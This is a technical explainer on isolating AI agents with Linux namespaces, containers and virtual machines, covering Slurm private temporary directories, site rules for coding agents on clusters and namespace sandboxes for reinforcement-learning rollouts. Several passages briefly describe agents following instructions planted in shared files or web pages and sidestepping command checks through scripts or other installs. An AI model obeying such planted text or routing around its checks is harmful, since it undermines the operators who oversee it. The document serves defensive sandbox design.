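# Isolating AI agents with operating-system namespaces or virtual machines, and the problem of shared files

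## How an operating system separates programs, and what they still share

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, edits files and calls other software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Nobody knows in advance which commands the model will choose, so people usually run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs are called its host.

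Linux and other operating systems can sandbox each job by giving it a private view of parts of the machine, such as its own list of processes or its own directory for temporary files. The other broad approach is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own operating system. With either method, agents still need to share some things, such as a user's folders, a code repository, or a cache of downloaded packages. Each of these is a gap in the isolation that whoever builds the sandbox has to leave deliberately.

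### Processes, users and permissions

A process is a running instance of a program. It has its own memory, a numeric process ID (PID) and the ID of the user it belongs to. To read the disk or use the network card, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each request and then either carries it out or returns an error. All programs on a machine use the same kernel to get files, memory and network access. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's survey of sandboxing methods.

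For files, that check depends on the user. Every file has an owner, a group and separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, the group and everybody else. The kernel compares the IDs of the process with those of the file, regardless of which program makes the request. A process passes its user and group IDs on to any process it starts, as a copy of the Linux manual at Root.cz explains. A person's text editor, mail program and agent therefore all have the same ID, as does every command the agent runs. This means the agent can open the person's private keys if the editor can.

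Similarly, a process without special privileges can send a signal to another process, including the signal that ends it, if their user IDs match, according to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*. Calling `kill` with -1 instead of a process number sends the signal to every process the caller has permission to signal. An agent that does this by mistake can end its user's whole session, including other agents.

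Memory is better protected, because the kernel gives each process its own address space. But on Linux, a process can use ptrace, a system call for debuggers, to inspect and change another process run by the same user, unless the administrator has restricted ptrace.

All of this is sensible as long as a user's programs do what the user wants. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a position paper without experiments, Sharma and Shah (2026) point out that operating systems are designed for a stable user or service with known privileges, whereas an agent's behaviour can change while it runs. Pirch and colleagues instead compare the language model to the user, an untrusted actor whose requests something else has to check, and I think this comparison is more useful for sandboxing. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code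 that processed incoming text.

### What each namespace hides

A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of one resource. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A program creates a namespace by setting a flag in one of two system calls: clone, which starts a new process, or unshare, which a running process applies to itself. It can set several flags to create several namespaces at once. Creating most types requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, one of the capabilities into which Linux divides the powers of the administrator (root), but since Linux 3.8 any process can create a user namespace without it.

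The mount namespace matters most for shared files. Mounting a file system attaches it to a directory, so that a disk or network share appears as part of the directory tree. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second path. Each mount namespace has its own list of mounts. According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of the old namespace's list, so it hides nothing until someone changes that list. Mount namespaces separate only the lists of mounts, so if two namespaces mount the same disk, a file that a process writes in one also appears in the other.

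A PID namespace numbers its processes separately, starting at 1. These processes can send signals only to processes in the same namespace or in namespaces nested below it, but processes in the parent namespace can still see and stop them. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, which conveniently clears up anything an agent left running in the background. Linux presents information on processes through the /proc directory, which, according to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, lists the processes visible to the process that mounted it. A sandbox that keeps the host's /proc therefore also keeps the host's process list, so its builder has to mount a new /proc.

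Inside a user namespace, a process can have user ID 0, the administrator's ID, and full powers over the other namespaces that the user namespace owns, while remaining an ordinary user outside. But when the process accesses files, the kernel translates its IDs back to the outside ones (Linux man-pages, *user_namespaces(7)*), so "root" in such a sandbox can open any file that the user who started it can open. A user without privileges on the host can map only their own ID into the namespace, so two sandboxes that the same person starts this way access files as the same user. Setting the calendar clock and loading kernel modules aren't covered by any namespace and require privileges on the host itself.

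A network namespace isolates network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. A new one has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one, commonly a pair of virtual network devices that works like a pipe between two namespaces. According to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, the namespace also isolates "abstract" UNIX sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. It does not isolate UNIX sockets that have a path in the file system, so a sandbox with no network can still reach a service on the host if the service's socket is in a folder that the sandbox can open.

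The IPC (inter-process communication) namespace has the same kind of limit. It covers older forms of shared memory and message queues, which programs find by something other than a file path, according to Linux man-pages' *ipc_namespaces(7)*. The mount namespace again covers anything with a path. The three remaining namespace types cover the host name, the clocks that count time since start-up, and the view of the control groups described below.

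### chroot, cgroups, seccomp and Landlock

The chroot mechanism, which predates namespaces, changes the directory that a process treats as the top of the file tree. The process can no longer use paths above that directory. However, chroot does not isolate mounts, the network or other processes, and a process with administrator rights can escape by known methods.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can start. These limits keep one job from taking resources the others need. Cgroups do not hide anything from the processes or block their access to anything.

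A seccomp filter is a small program, attached to a process, that decides which system calls the process may make. Docker, a container program, blocks around 40 to 50 system calls by default and leaves about 300 available, according to shayon.dev. The filter can check a call's number and numeric arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer to read a file path, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "write only inside this project".

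Landlock lets a process give up access to all but a list of directories, for itself and for everything it later starts, without administrator rights. This suits an agent that is meant to work in one directory, its workspace. However, Landlock doesn't create separate copies of the listed directories, so two agents that both have /tmp on their lists share the same /tmp.

### Two jobs and one /tmp

Suppose a user, Ana, starts two builds of a program on one machine, job A for the old version and job B for the new. The build script writes its messages to /tmp/build.log, and the permissions let both jobs write to that file and empty it. Job B starts a minute after job A and empties the file when it opens it, as scripts normally do with a log, so job A's earlier messages are lost. If job A is still running, its later messages go into the same file as job B's, and Ana may see a success message and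 attribute it to the wrong build.

The remedy is a /tmp for each job. A launcher with administrator rights could set one up for job A like this:

```
install -d -m 700 -o ana /srv/jobs/a/tmp
unshare --mount bash
mount --make-rprivate /
mount --bind /srv/jobs/a/tmp /tmp
su ana -c ./build.sh
```

The first line creates a directory on disk, owned by Ana. The second opens a shell in a new mount namespace, which starts with copies of the host's mounts. The fourth makes job A's directory appear at /tmp, and the last starts the build under Ana's ID. The same commands set up job B with its own directory. Both scripts still write to /tmp/build.log without any changes, but their logs are stored in separate directories.

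Leaving out the third line can undo the separation between jobs, because Linux can pass mounts from one namespace to another. This feature was added because people otherwise had to mount a newly inserted optical disk again in every namespace. Each mount has a propagation type. New mounts under a "shared" mount also appear in the other namespaces that hold a copy of it, while new mounts under a "private" one do not. On most modern systems, the start-up program, systemd, marks all mounts as shared. If a launcher copied them unchanged and then mounted job A's directory at /tmp, that directory would also appear at /tmp on the host and in any other job that shared the mount. Job B's directory would then be mounted over it everywhere, including in job A. According to the Linux man-pages, the unshare command has made all mounts private by default since version 2.27 of its package, but a launcher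 that makes the system call directly must do so itself. Mounts can also be set to "slave", which lets the job receive new mounts from the host without sending any back.

When the job's last process ends, the kernel normally removes the namespace and its bind mount. The files stay in /srv/jobs/a/tmp until the launcher deletes them, usually when the job ends. This setup gives the job a private temporary directory, a /tmp visible to only that job. Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, can set one up for every job.

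The bind mount alone does not hide job A's /tmp from job B, because both jobs run as Ana and job B could open /srv/jobs/a/tmp by its real path. The launcher can prevent this by closing /srv/jobs to everyone but the administrator. The bind mount at /tmp still works, because its path does not pass through the closed directory. Job B could also use /proc, where the entry for each process includes a link to that process's view of the file tree. If the jobs share a /proc, job B can follow the link for one of job A's processes and read A's /tmp. A PID namespace with its own /proc prevents this.

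The two jobs still share much else. Both read and write Ana's home directory, which holds her settings, keys and caches. They share a network, so if job A starts a test server on port 8080, job B cannot use that port and may test A's server by mistake. They also share a disk, so a heavy write by one slows the other, although a cgroup can limit how fast each job writes. Both make their system calls to the same kernel.

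### Whose kernel answers?

The heavier kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host's kernel they share. A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, resource limits and file system image (a packed directory tree with the programs it needs), and it uses the host's kernel. All containers on a machine therefore run the same kernel code when they make system calls, and those calls work on many of the same internal data structures. A bug in how the kernel handles a malformed network packet exposes all the containers at once.

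shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries". That is a little too strong, given that a PID namespace really does stop a process from signalling its neighbours. It holds for errors in the kernel, which no namespace can repair, and for errors in the software that sets the namespaces up. In January 2024 a flaw became public in runc, the program that starts most Linux containers: it left a handle to a host directory open when it passed control to the container, and a program inside could use the handle to reach the host's files. The mount namespace itself was intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, in which badly timed mounts let a container write to protected paths on the host.

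A user-space kernel is an ordinary process on the host that answers most of a sandboxed program's system calls itself. It makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is the main example. To escape the sandbox, an attacker has to find a mistake in the user-space kernel and then break out of it through that smaller set of calls.

In a virtual machine (VM), the program's system calls go to a kernel inside the VM. That kernel and the programs running on it are called the guest. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, controls their access to the real hardware. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest, and needs another flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor to get out of it. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated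 devices, designed to limit the extra startup time and memory that a second kernel requires.

Programs separated in these ways can still change each other's files if they can write to the same directory. If Ana runs her two builds in two virtual machines and gives both write access to her home directory, each has its own kernel, process list and /tmp, but either can overwrite the other's settings.

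### Shared state

Shared state is anything that more than one sandbox can read and at least one can change. The most obvious kind is files, such as a home directory or a folder of results. Programs can also share a region of memory and exchange data there without writing to disk. Services such as databases and package servers are shared state too, because one sandbox can fetch what another stores there, even if the two have no files or network addresses in common except the server's address. Repositories combine several of these kinds. They hold files and their history, and often settings and scripts that run when somebody uses the repository.

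A hundred sandboxes can read the same copy of a programming library without affecting each other, as long as nobody changes it while they are using it. Linux can stop the sandboxes from changing it, because a bind mount that the host has marked read-only stays read-only in a less privileged mount namespace, even for a process that is "root" there. When sandboxes have to write, copy-on-write is often the compromise. They all read one copy of the data, and the system copies only the parts that one of them changes. Each sandbox then has its own version, and somebody has to merge the versions later if the work belongs together.

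Shared text needs more care with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent may treat a strange sentence in a notes file as an instruction, while a compiler would ignore it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. Such agents' written safety rules are also part of that input, and later text can override them. An agent in one sandbox can therefore affect an agent in another through a shared file that contains no program code and breaks no permission rules.

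### Three reasons to isolate

People isolate jobs for different reasons, and a sandbox that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Preventing accidents is the least demanding goal of isolation. Ana's two builds conflicted only because they used the same file name in /tmp. Giving each build a private /tmp fixes that, and so would a more careful script. It hardly matters here that the builds share a kernel, or that a program written to reach the other build's files could do so.

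Reproducibility is a separate requirement, which means that a job gives the same result whenever and wherever it runs. This can fail even when no other job is running. If yesterday's build left a newer package in Ana's cache, today's build may succeed on her machine and fail on a colleague's. The job needs a known starting state, which is why containers begin from a fixed image, and someone has to delete what it leaves behind. A strong boundary doesn't provide either of these, since a virtual machine that keeps its disk between runs also keeps the leftover files.

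The third reason is to contain a program that tries to get out. Everything the program shares with the rest of the system then matters, especially the kernel, because the program may use even an obscure route. shayon.dev puts untrusted code on a server with many customers in this group and recommends gVisor or a microVM for it. It groups coding agents on a developer's own laptop with accidents, because such an agent is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused", and considers operating-system rules on file and network access enough for them. But an agent can move from the second group to the first. If it reads a web page that contains hostile instructions, it can start following them with all the permissions it already had.

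The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in 1973, in "A Note on the Confinement Problem". He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it leaked none of it. He distinguished routes that exist to carry information, such as the bill that the program's owner receives, from routes that nobody intended as a channel, such as the program's effect on the machine's load.

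Ana's disk is an unintended channel between the jobs. Job A could write heavily for one second to signal a 1 and pause for one second to signal a 0, while job B times its own writes to read the signal. Putting the jobs in separate virtual machines does not by itself remove this channel, because both guests may still wait for the same disk. But the channel is slow and noisy, and it works only if both jobs cooperate. A shared folder carries whole files at full speed, even if the job reading them isn't knowingly taking part. No namespace or hypervisor will stop this, because someone set up the folder for the jobs to use.

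## A private temporary directory for every job on a shared cluster

A research cluster is a group of computers, or nodes, that many people use at once. Users edit files and prepare jobs on a few login nodes. To run a job, they ask a scheduler for processors, memory and time on the compute nodes, and the job waits in a queue until these are available. Many clusters use Slurm, a scheduler developed by SchedMD. Slurm can put several jobs on one compute node, from the same user or different users, so two jobs can conflict over that node's /tmp as Ana's builds did.

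Programs on clusters use many temporary files and often leave them behind after crashing. Open MPI, a library that passes messages between the processes of a parallel program, stores information about those processes in a temporary directory, according to the University of Delaware's *The auto_tmpdir Plugin for Per-job Temporary Directories*. Other libraries exchange data through /dev/shm, a directory whose files exist only in memory. The TMPDIR variable specifies where programs should put temporary files, but some always write to /tmp.

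Delaware's plugin for Slurm gives each job its own mount namespace before bind-mounting the job's directory over /tmp. Without the namespace, each new job's directory would cover the /tmp of the jobs already running on the node. The two plugins that come with Slurm also give each job a mount namespace first.

### From the start of a job to its end

The newer of Slurm's own plugins is namespace/linux. An administrator configures it with a short file such as this one:

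```
defaults:
  auto_base_path: true
  base_path: "/var/nvme/storage"
  dirs: "/tmp,/dev/shm,/var/tmp"
  clone_ns_flags:
    - "CLONE_NEWPID"
```

The plugin keeps jobs' temporary files in a directory called the base path, here on a fast local disk. According to SchedMD's *namespace.yaml*, the manual page for this file, every node needs its own base path, even on a shared file system. A job that runs on several nodes has the same job number on each, so without separate base paths its parts could end up using the same directory.

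When a job starts, the plugin creates a directory named after the job number under the base path. It then creates a mount namespace and binds a subdirectory of that directory at /tmp. In an example in SchedMD's *Namespace Plugins*, job 7 has /storage/7/.7 privately mounted at /tmp. For /dev/shm, the plugin mounts a new in-memory file system instead. The job's user can list the mounts and see where /tmp really is, but cannot open that path because the administrator owns /storage/7. Ana's launcher had to block access to the real path in the same way.

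The CLONE_NEWPID line in the file above adds a PID namespace with its own /proc. The ps command then lists only the job's processes and process 1, Slurm's slurmstepd. The plugin can also add a user namespace, but unless the site supplies its own script, the namespace maps every user and group, so the job can open the same files as before. The plugin has no setting for a network namespace, but a site's script can make the job join more namespaces.

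Users sometimes log in to a compute node over SSH while their job is running there, for example to look at its output. A Slurm setting controls whether the login session tries to join the job's namespace. If the session doesn't join, its /tmp is the node's ordinary one, which doesn't contain the job's files.

When the job ends, the plugin unmounts the private directories and deletes all the files in them. A site can add a script that runs just before this.

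The older plugin, namespace/tmpfs, creates only the private directories. A site that also wants Slurm to separate its jobs' process lists has to rely on the fairly new namespace/linux, which SchedMD added in version 25.11, according to its *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*. Jacobsen (2026), in *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, advised sites to move to the new plugin when feasible. Two weeks earlier, Garey (2026), in *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5*, had listed fixes for several bugs that made it unstable.

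### What two jobs on one node still share

At NERSC, a US government computing centre, Samuel (2025) confirmed in *Seeking advice on using CloneNSScript and SLURM_NS to modify a namespace* that two jobs on the same node could not see each other's files in the private directories. The jobs share almost everything outside those directories. Both can use their user's home directory and project folders, which are usually on file servers that all nodes reach over the network. The largest shared file system is typically a parallel one, which spreads its files over many servers.

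If Ana ran her two builds as Slurm jobs on one node, they would still share her home directory, the network and the kernel. They would also share /var/tmp, a second directory for temporary files, unless the administrator added it to the list, as in the file above.

Private directories can also share a disk. According to LRZ's *Local Node Filesystem*, all jobs on a node at this German supercomputing centre share about 800 GB for their private /tmp directories, without a quota, so one job can fill the disk for the others. NeSI's *Temporary Directories* describes a different arrangement in New Zealand, where each job's /tmp is in memory and users have to include its size in the memory they request, so a job that writes too much there uses up its own allowance.

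All jobs also send their requests to the same scheduler. A job can submit more jobs and cancel other jobs by the same user.

### Which directories should be private?

The first version of Slurm's plugin always made both /tmp and /dev/shm private. In *Allow job_container/tmpfs to work without private /tmp*, Dockendorf (2021) asked SchedMD for a way to make only /dev/shm private. His site, the Ohio Supercomputer Center, mounted its nodes' local disks directly at /tmp and did not need a private /tmp.

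Administrators at other sites wanted more directories made private, or more control over them. Princeton needed private /var/tmp and /var/locks directories as well as /tmp. Brussels wanted at least /var/tmp added, and Harvard wanted to choose the directories itself. Another administrator might need /tmp in memory on one cluster and on a local disk on another. SchedMD made the list of directories configurable for version 23.02, and namespace/linux now has separate settings for each directory. By 2025 NERSC had also given each job a private /run/user, which holds files for users' login sessions. Samuel had to write a script that creates the user's folder there for each job.

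These administrators' lists differ because they mount disks in different places and run programs that write to different directories, not because they disagreed about how far to trust their users. A default list can't suit all of them, and a site may have to change its own list when it installs new software.

### Files that the next job cannot find

If one of Ana's jobs unpacks a data set in /tmp, her next job cannot use it, even on the same node, because the plugin gives each job a new directory and deletes it when the job ends. A job that uses several nodes has a separate /tmp on each, stored on that node's own disk or in its memory. One part of the job therefore cannot read a file that another part wrote to /tmp on a different node.

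LRZ tells its users to copy their data to /tmp when a job starts, run the calculation there and copy the results back before the job ends. The system deletes the directory even if the job runs out of time, so long calculations need to save intermediate results elsewhere. University of Delaware users can ask for a /tmp on the parallel file system that all nodes of a job share, and can keep its files after the job to find a mistake in a script.

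Every job on the cluster at BIH, a Berlin institute, has a private /tmp, but BIH's *Temporary Files* generally recommends the shared file system for temporary files because forgotten files can fill a node's local disk. However, the recommended setup creates one directory for each user on each node, so two jobs that a user runs on the same node share a temporary directory again.

An agent that does not know about private directories may prepare input files in /tmp on a login node and then submit a job that reads them, but the job will find an empty directory. Notes that an agent keeps in a job's /tmp also disappear when the job ends. The agent can avoid both problems by using a folder on the parallel file system, but then the user's other jobs can change its files.

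### How agents use a cluster

Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied a Harvard cluster with more than 1,740 compute nodes from 7 July to 1 August 2026, during which 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. They combined Slurm's records with data from a monitor that read the list of processes on the login nodes five times a second. Agents run under their users' accounts, so the researchers used each process's ancestry to tell agents' processes from people's. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, and as a person's if it descended from an interactive shell with no agent among its ancestors. They left out all other processes.

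Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of the observed users and accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, while people cancelled 2.3%. Agents often seemed to start a job to test a script, look at its early output, cancel it and submit a corrected version. They also sent the scheduler 3.18 queries per submitted job, compared with 1.87 for people, partly because some checked in a tight loop whether a job had finished. Giving every job its own /tmp does not reduce this load.

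A private temporary directory also doesn't protect the parallel file system. Per user, agents walked through directory trees 7.9 times as often as people and searched them recursively 6.7 times as often. Each search sends many small requests to servers built for large transfers. According to Zheng and colleagues, these file systems limit how much a user can store but offer little control over the rate of such requests, so one agent searching a large folder can slow down everybody else.

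The comparison has a weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, in that agent users and non-users are different people. Someone who tries many versions of an experiment may cancel more jobs with or without an agent, and may also be more likely to use one. Comparing the same users before and after they started using agents would help to separate the effect of agents from that of users' working habits. The paper also attributes the 55.8% share sometimes to agents and sometimes to the people who run them, who may have submitted some of these jobs by hand. The figures are still good evidence that this group puts a heavy load on the services that all jobs share.

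Zheng and colleagues also found that the agents of 140 users issued 5,612 commands to end a process, while 8 people issued 24. These counts do not show how often an agent ended the wrong process. The study also found 127 exposed API keys, which are passwords for online services. An agent can expose a key by putting it in a command, because other users on the node may be able to read the command in the process list. If every job on a compute node has its own PID namespace, the jobs cannot read each other's commands. Putting only the agent in a PID namespace on a login node does not hide its commands from other users, because processes outside the namespace can still see those inside it.

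Slurm's plugins do not help on login nodes, because an agent that a user starts there is not a job. Slurm creates no namespace for it, and it normally uses the same /tmp as everyone else on the node. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attestation is All You Need* that an agent may follow instructions planted in a shared /tmp or project folder. A private /tmp removes the first risk, but the agent may still follow instructions planted in the project folder.

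### Why an Apptainer container is not enough

Clusters seldom let users run Docker, which traditionally needs administrator rights. They commonly offer the container program Apptainer instead. Apptainer's *Admin Quick Start* describes its approach as "integration over isolation". This approach is meant to let researchers run the same software on different clusters while still using their files, graphics processors and fast networks.

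By default, an Apptainer container includes the user's home directory, the current working directory, /tmp, /var/tmp and the host's /proc, according to Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts*. It also shares the host's processes and network. An agent in such a container has its own set of installed programs but can still change the user's real files. If the container runs in a Slurm job with a private /tmp, it uses that /tmp, but Slurm provides the separation.

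The --containall option replaces the home and temporary directories with empty ones in memory and also separates the processes, but the network stays shared. The user then has to add the folders the agent needs, and the agent can change any folder added with write access.

### Rules for agents at Purdue, USC and CSCS

Common agents come with sandboxes, but these need features that a cluster may not provide. Codex, for example, uses bubblewrap, which starts programs in new namespaces. Purdue RCAC's *On the Cluster (Login Nodes)* warns that such sandboxes are often unavailable on shared login nodes. Apptainer is not a substitute, because Purdue's configuration gives containers write access to the user's home, scratch and project folders. ("Scratch" is the large file system for running jobs, which Purdue does not back up.) Purdue allows agents on login nodes as long as heavy work goes through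 Slurm, and tells users to treat the agent's own permission settings as the main control.

The University of Southern California installs such settings for its users. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes three layers, which apply automatically to Claude Code and Codex. The first is a file of instructions for the model, with facts about the cluster and its rules. The second is a list of actions that are forbidden or need the user's approval, kept in a file that only an administrator can change. The third is a script that checks each shell command or file action before the agent carries it out. It blocks heavy computation on login nodes and prompts the user before the agent submits a job. It also blocks commands that would destroy another research group's data, even where the file permissions would allow them.

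The USC team checked that the script gave the expected answers for hundreds of invented actions, without executing them. It then tried the agents in more than sixty real situations on the cluster and adjusted the rules, but USC CARC doesn't report how often the agents did something harmful. A user can also avoid the rules by installing a different copy of Codex. Zheng and colleagues point out that checking commands is not enough, because an agent can get the same effect as a blocked command indirectly, through a script. The namespaces that Slurm creates for a job, by contrast, apply to every program in it, however the agent starts the program.

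The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) asks people not to run agents on its login nodes. Its *Using coding agents on Alps* recommends a compute node or the user's own computer instead. One of its examples puts the agent in a container with a read-only mount of the project folder, a writable folder for results, and the agent's own settings. Slurm is not available in that container, so the agent cannot submit jobs.

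Another example uses bubblewrap to make the whole file system read-only except the working directory and an output folder. The agent also gets a private /tmp and its own PID and IPC namespaces. It can still read most of the user's files, so the example hides the SSH key folder behind an empty one. CSCS has not enabled Landlock, so tools that depend on it do not work there.

Some agents run on a user's own computer and send commands to the cluster over SSH. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* explains how to use Slurm to run these commands on a compute node instead of the shared login node.

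### Jobs that run outside the sandbox

Many research tasks require an agent to submit jobs, which run outside any sandbox that covers only the agent's own node. On Linux, a process inherits the namespaces of the program that starts it, but an agent does not start a Slurm job itself. It sends a request to the scheduler, and Slurm starts the job on a compute node under the user's account. CSCS warns that such a job has full access to that account, no matter how strictly the user has limited the agent.

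The open-source project agent-sandbox deals with this by placing a proxy between the agent and Slurm. The project's *Architecture* explains that the sandbox blocks Slurm's usual commands and login credentials and provides replacement commands with the same names. These pass each request to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the job's options and confirms that its working directory is inside the project, then submits the job so that it starts the same kind of sandbox on the compute node. The agent can use Slurm much as before, but its jobs run under limits similar to its own.

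The table compares the default settings of Slurm's newer plugin, Apptainer, and the main version of agent-sandbox, which uses bubblewrap. The entries for Apptainer's processes and network come from agent-sandbox's *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*. That project has an interest in the comparison, but Apptainer's own documentation confirms the entries for files.

| | Slurm job, namespace/linux | Apptainer | Apptainer with --containall | agent-sandbox |
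|---|---|---|---|---|
| /tmp | private | host's | private | private |
| Process list | host's (private if set) | host's | private | private |
| Home directory | user's | user's | empty | empty, with selected parts added |
| Network | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Submitting jobs | no added limits | no added limits | no added limits | through the proxy |

The agents need the network to reach their model provider, and Slurm and the file servers depend on it too. An agent in any of these setups can therefore still send the user's data elsewhere unless the site restricts the network separately. *agent sandbox* calls the project a best-effort layer and "not a security product". On systems without bubblewrap, its fallback version can use Landlock, but then the agent can bypass the proxy. According to CSCS, jobs submitted through FirecREST, its web interface to the cluster, do not pass through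 the proxy either.

Agents that use the proxy can still interfere with each other through the scheduler. By default, an agent may cancel any job another sandboxed agent submitted from the same project directory, according to agent-sandbox. This helps when one agent continues another's work, but two agents working on a project at the same time can cancel each other's jobs. The user can prevent this by limiting each agent to the jobs from its own session.

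## Training coding agents in namespaces instead of containers

Slurm's private /tmp separates a job from the other jobs on its node, but a single job can contain many agents that also need to be separated from each other. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For a coding agent, a task is usually to fix a bug in a software project, and the score depends on whether the project's tests pass after the agent edits the code.

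Training compares several attempts at the same task, known as rollouts. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discards tasks on which all attempts succeed or all fail, because comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. A typical setup runs eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so 128 agents work at once before each model update. Each agent needs its own copy of the project, because if the eight agents on a task edited the same files, the tests would score a mixture of their work.

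Companies train on a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), one job on DeepSeek's platform may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks.

### The cost of a container for every attempt

Most training systems start a container for each attempt, from an image made for that task. The image holds a Linux file system, a Python installation, the project and the packages it needs. The Centre for Software Excellence puts the average image at about 1.4 GB. It estimates that 128 simultaneous attempts can use more than 100 processors and nearly 1 TB of disk, or about 7 GB for each running container.

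In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yuan, Wu and colleagues replace the container with a mount namespace, a chroot and a private directory. They argue that most Python projects on GitHub need only the right version of Python and the right packages, not their own operating system image.

### How SWE-MiniSandbox builds a sandbox

In simplified form and with shortened paths, these commands prepare attempt number 17:

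```
unshare --mount bash
mount --bind /dev /runs/17/dev
mount --bind /conda /runs/17/conda
tar -xzf /cache/venv.tar.gz -C /runs/17
tar -xzf /cache/testbed.tar.gz -C /runs/17
chroot /runs/17 bash
```

After creating a mount namespace, the commands bind two shared directories into the attempt's private directory. SWE-MiniSandbox itself binds several system directories, including /root, /mnt and /dev. The tar commands unpack copies of the Python environment and the project. After the chroot, the project is at /testbed, where the agent can edit it without changing any other copy. SWE-MiniSandbox also copies in the agent's own tools, such as its file editor.

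The Python environment is a venv, a directory that contains a project's packages but not Python itself. Its `python` file is a symbolic link to a Python installation elsewhere on the disk. SWE-MiniSandbox keeps one installation for each Python version from 3.5 to 3.12, and all sandboxes share them through the bind mount at /conda. A typical environment therefore takes up only about 100 MB.

The shared Python installations must have the same paths inside the sandbox as outside, because the venv contains many fixed paths. For example, a link to /conda/3.9/bin/python would break if the installations appeared at /python inside the sandbox. SWE-MiniSandbox therefore keeps the paths of both the environment and the installations unchanged. According to its documentation, users should also not rename the directory of stored environments once they have filled it.

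The shared installations could let one attempt affect another. A bind mount is writable unless someone makes it read-only, and Yuan and colleagues don't mention doing so. If /conda is writable, an agent with administrator rights could damage a file there and break Python for every attempt that uses the same version. A writable /root could also carry settings and cached packages from one attempt to another.

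### How many sandboxes can unpack at once?

Starting a sandbox consists largely of reading and writing files. If all 128 sandboxes unpacked their archives at once, they would compete for the disk and slow each other down. Yuan and colleagues therefore limit how many unpack at the same time:

$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_C \le B$$

C is the number of sandboxes unpacking at once, b₁ to b_C are their average rates of disk traffic, and B is the rate the disk can sustain, which the researchers set to 2,000 MB per second. The limit is the largest C that satisfies the condition. The SWE-MiniSandbox documentation allows 50 MB per second for each sandbox, so the limit is 2,000 / 50 = 40, and if 128 sandboxes are ready to unpack, 88 must wait. If each sandbox had to move 100 MB, each round would take two seconds, and all 128 would finish in four rounds, or about eight seconds.

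In practice, preparation takes longer because it involves more than unpacking. In one of the researchers' tests, copying the project and the environment took nearly half of the preparation time, and setting up the namespace, mounts, chroot and terminal session took another 35%. The researchers attribute the setup time to the kernel having to do this for so many sandboxes at once.

### The comparison with Docker

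Yuan and colleagues trained three models both with SWE-MiniSandbox and with Docker. Two were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which the researchers first trained to imitate 5,000 successful attempts by a larger model. The third, SWE-Agent-7B, was an existing model for coding agents. Each model then trained once on each of 1,600 tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of projects to which language models had added bugs. This took 100 updates of 16 tasks each, with a limit of 300 seconds per attempt.

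The training ran on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, 184 CPU cores and an 800 GB disk. The Docker containers ran on a separate server with 32 cores and a 2 TB disk because, for security reasons, programs on GPU machines usually can't access Docker. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers limited SWE-MiniSandbox to 32 cores too. They tested all the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects, using its official container-based procedure.

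Every task in SWE-bench Verified has its own environment. The Docker images for these tasks took up 605 GB, while SWE-MiniSandbox's stored environments took up 89 GB. In SWE-smith, many tasks share an environment, and the Docker images took up 295 GB, compared with 13.5 GB for SWE-MiniSandbox. The table shows the average times in seconds and the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

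| Model | Sandbox | Preparation | Whole attempt | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Docker | 88.9 | 367.3 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 3B | SWE-MiniSandbox | 23.6 | 272.7 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 7B | Docker | 90.5 | 355.5 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B | SWE-MiniSandbox | 23.8 | 252.6 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| SWE-Agent-7B | Docker | 90.1 | 342.4 | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| SWE-Agent-7B | SWE-MiniSandbox | 23.1 | 291.2 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

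The final scores differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three tasks out of 500. Chance could easily produce such a difference, so the scores aren't evidence that either method is better, but a serious loss of quality would have shown up in them. With SWE-MiniSandbox, preparation took about 65 seconds less, and whole attempts were 15 to 29% shorter. For the 3B and 7B models, the agents' own work also took about 30 seconds less, perhaps because fewer of their commands reached a 60-second time limit.

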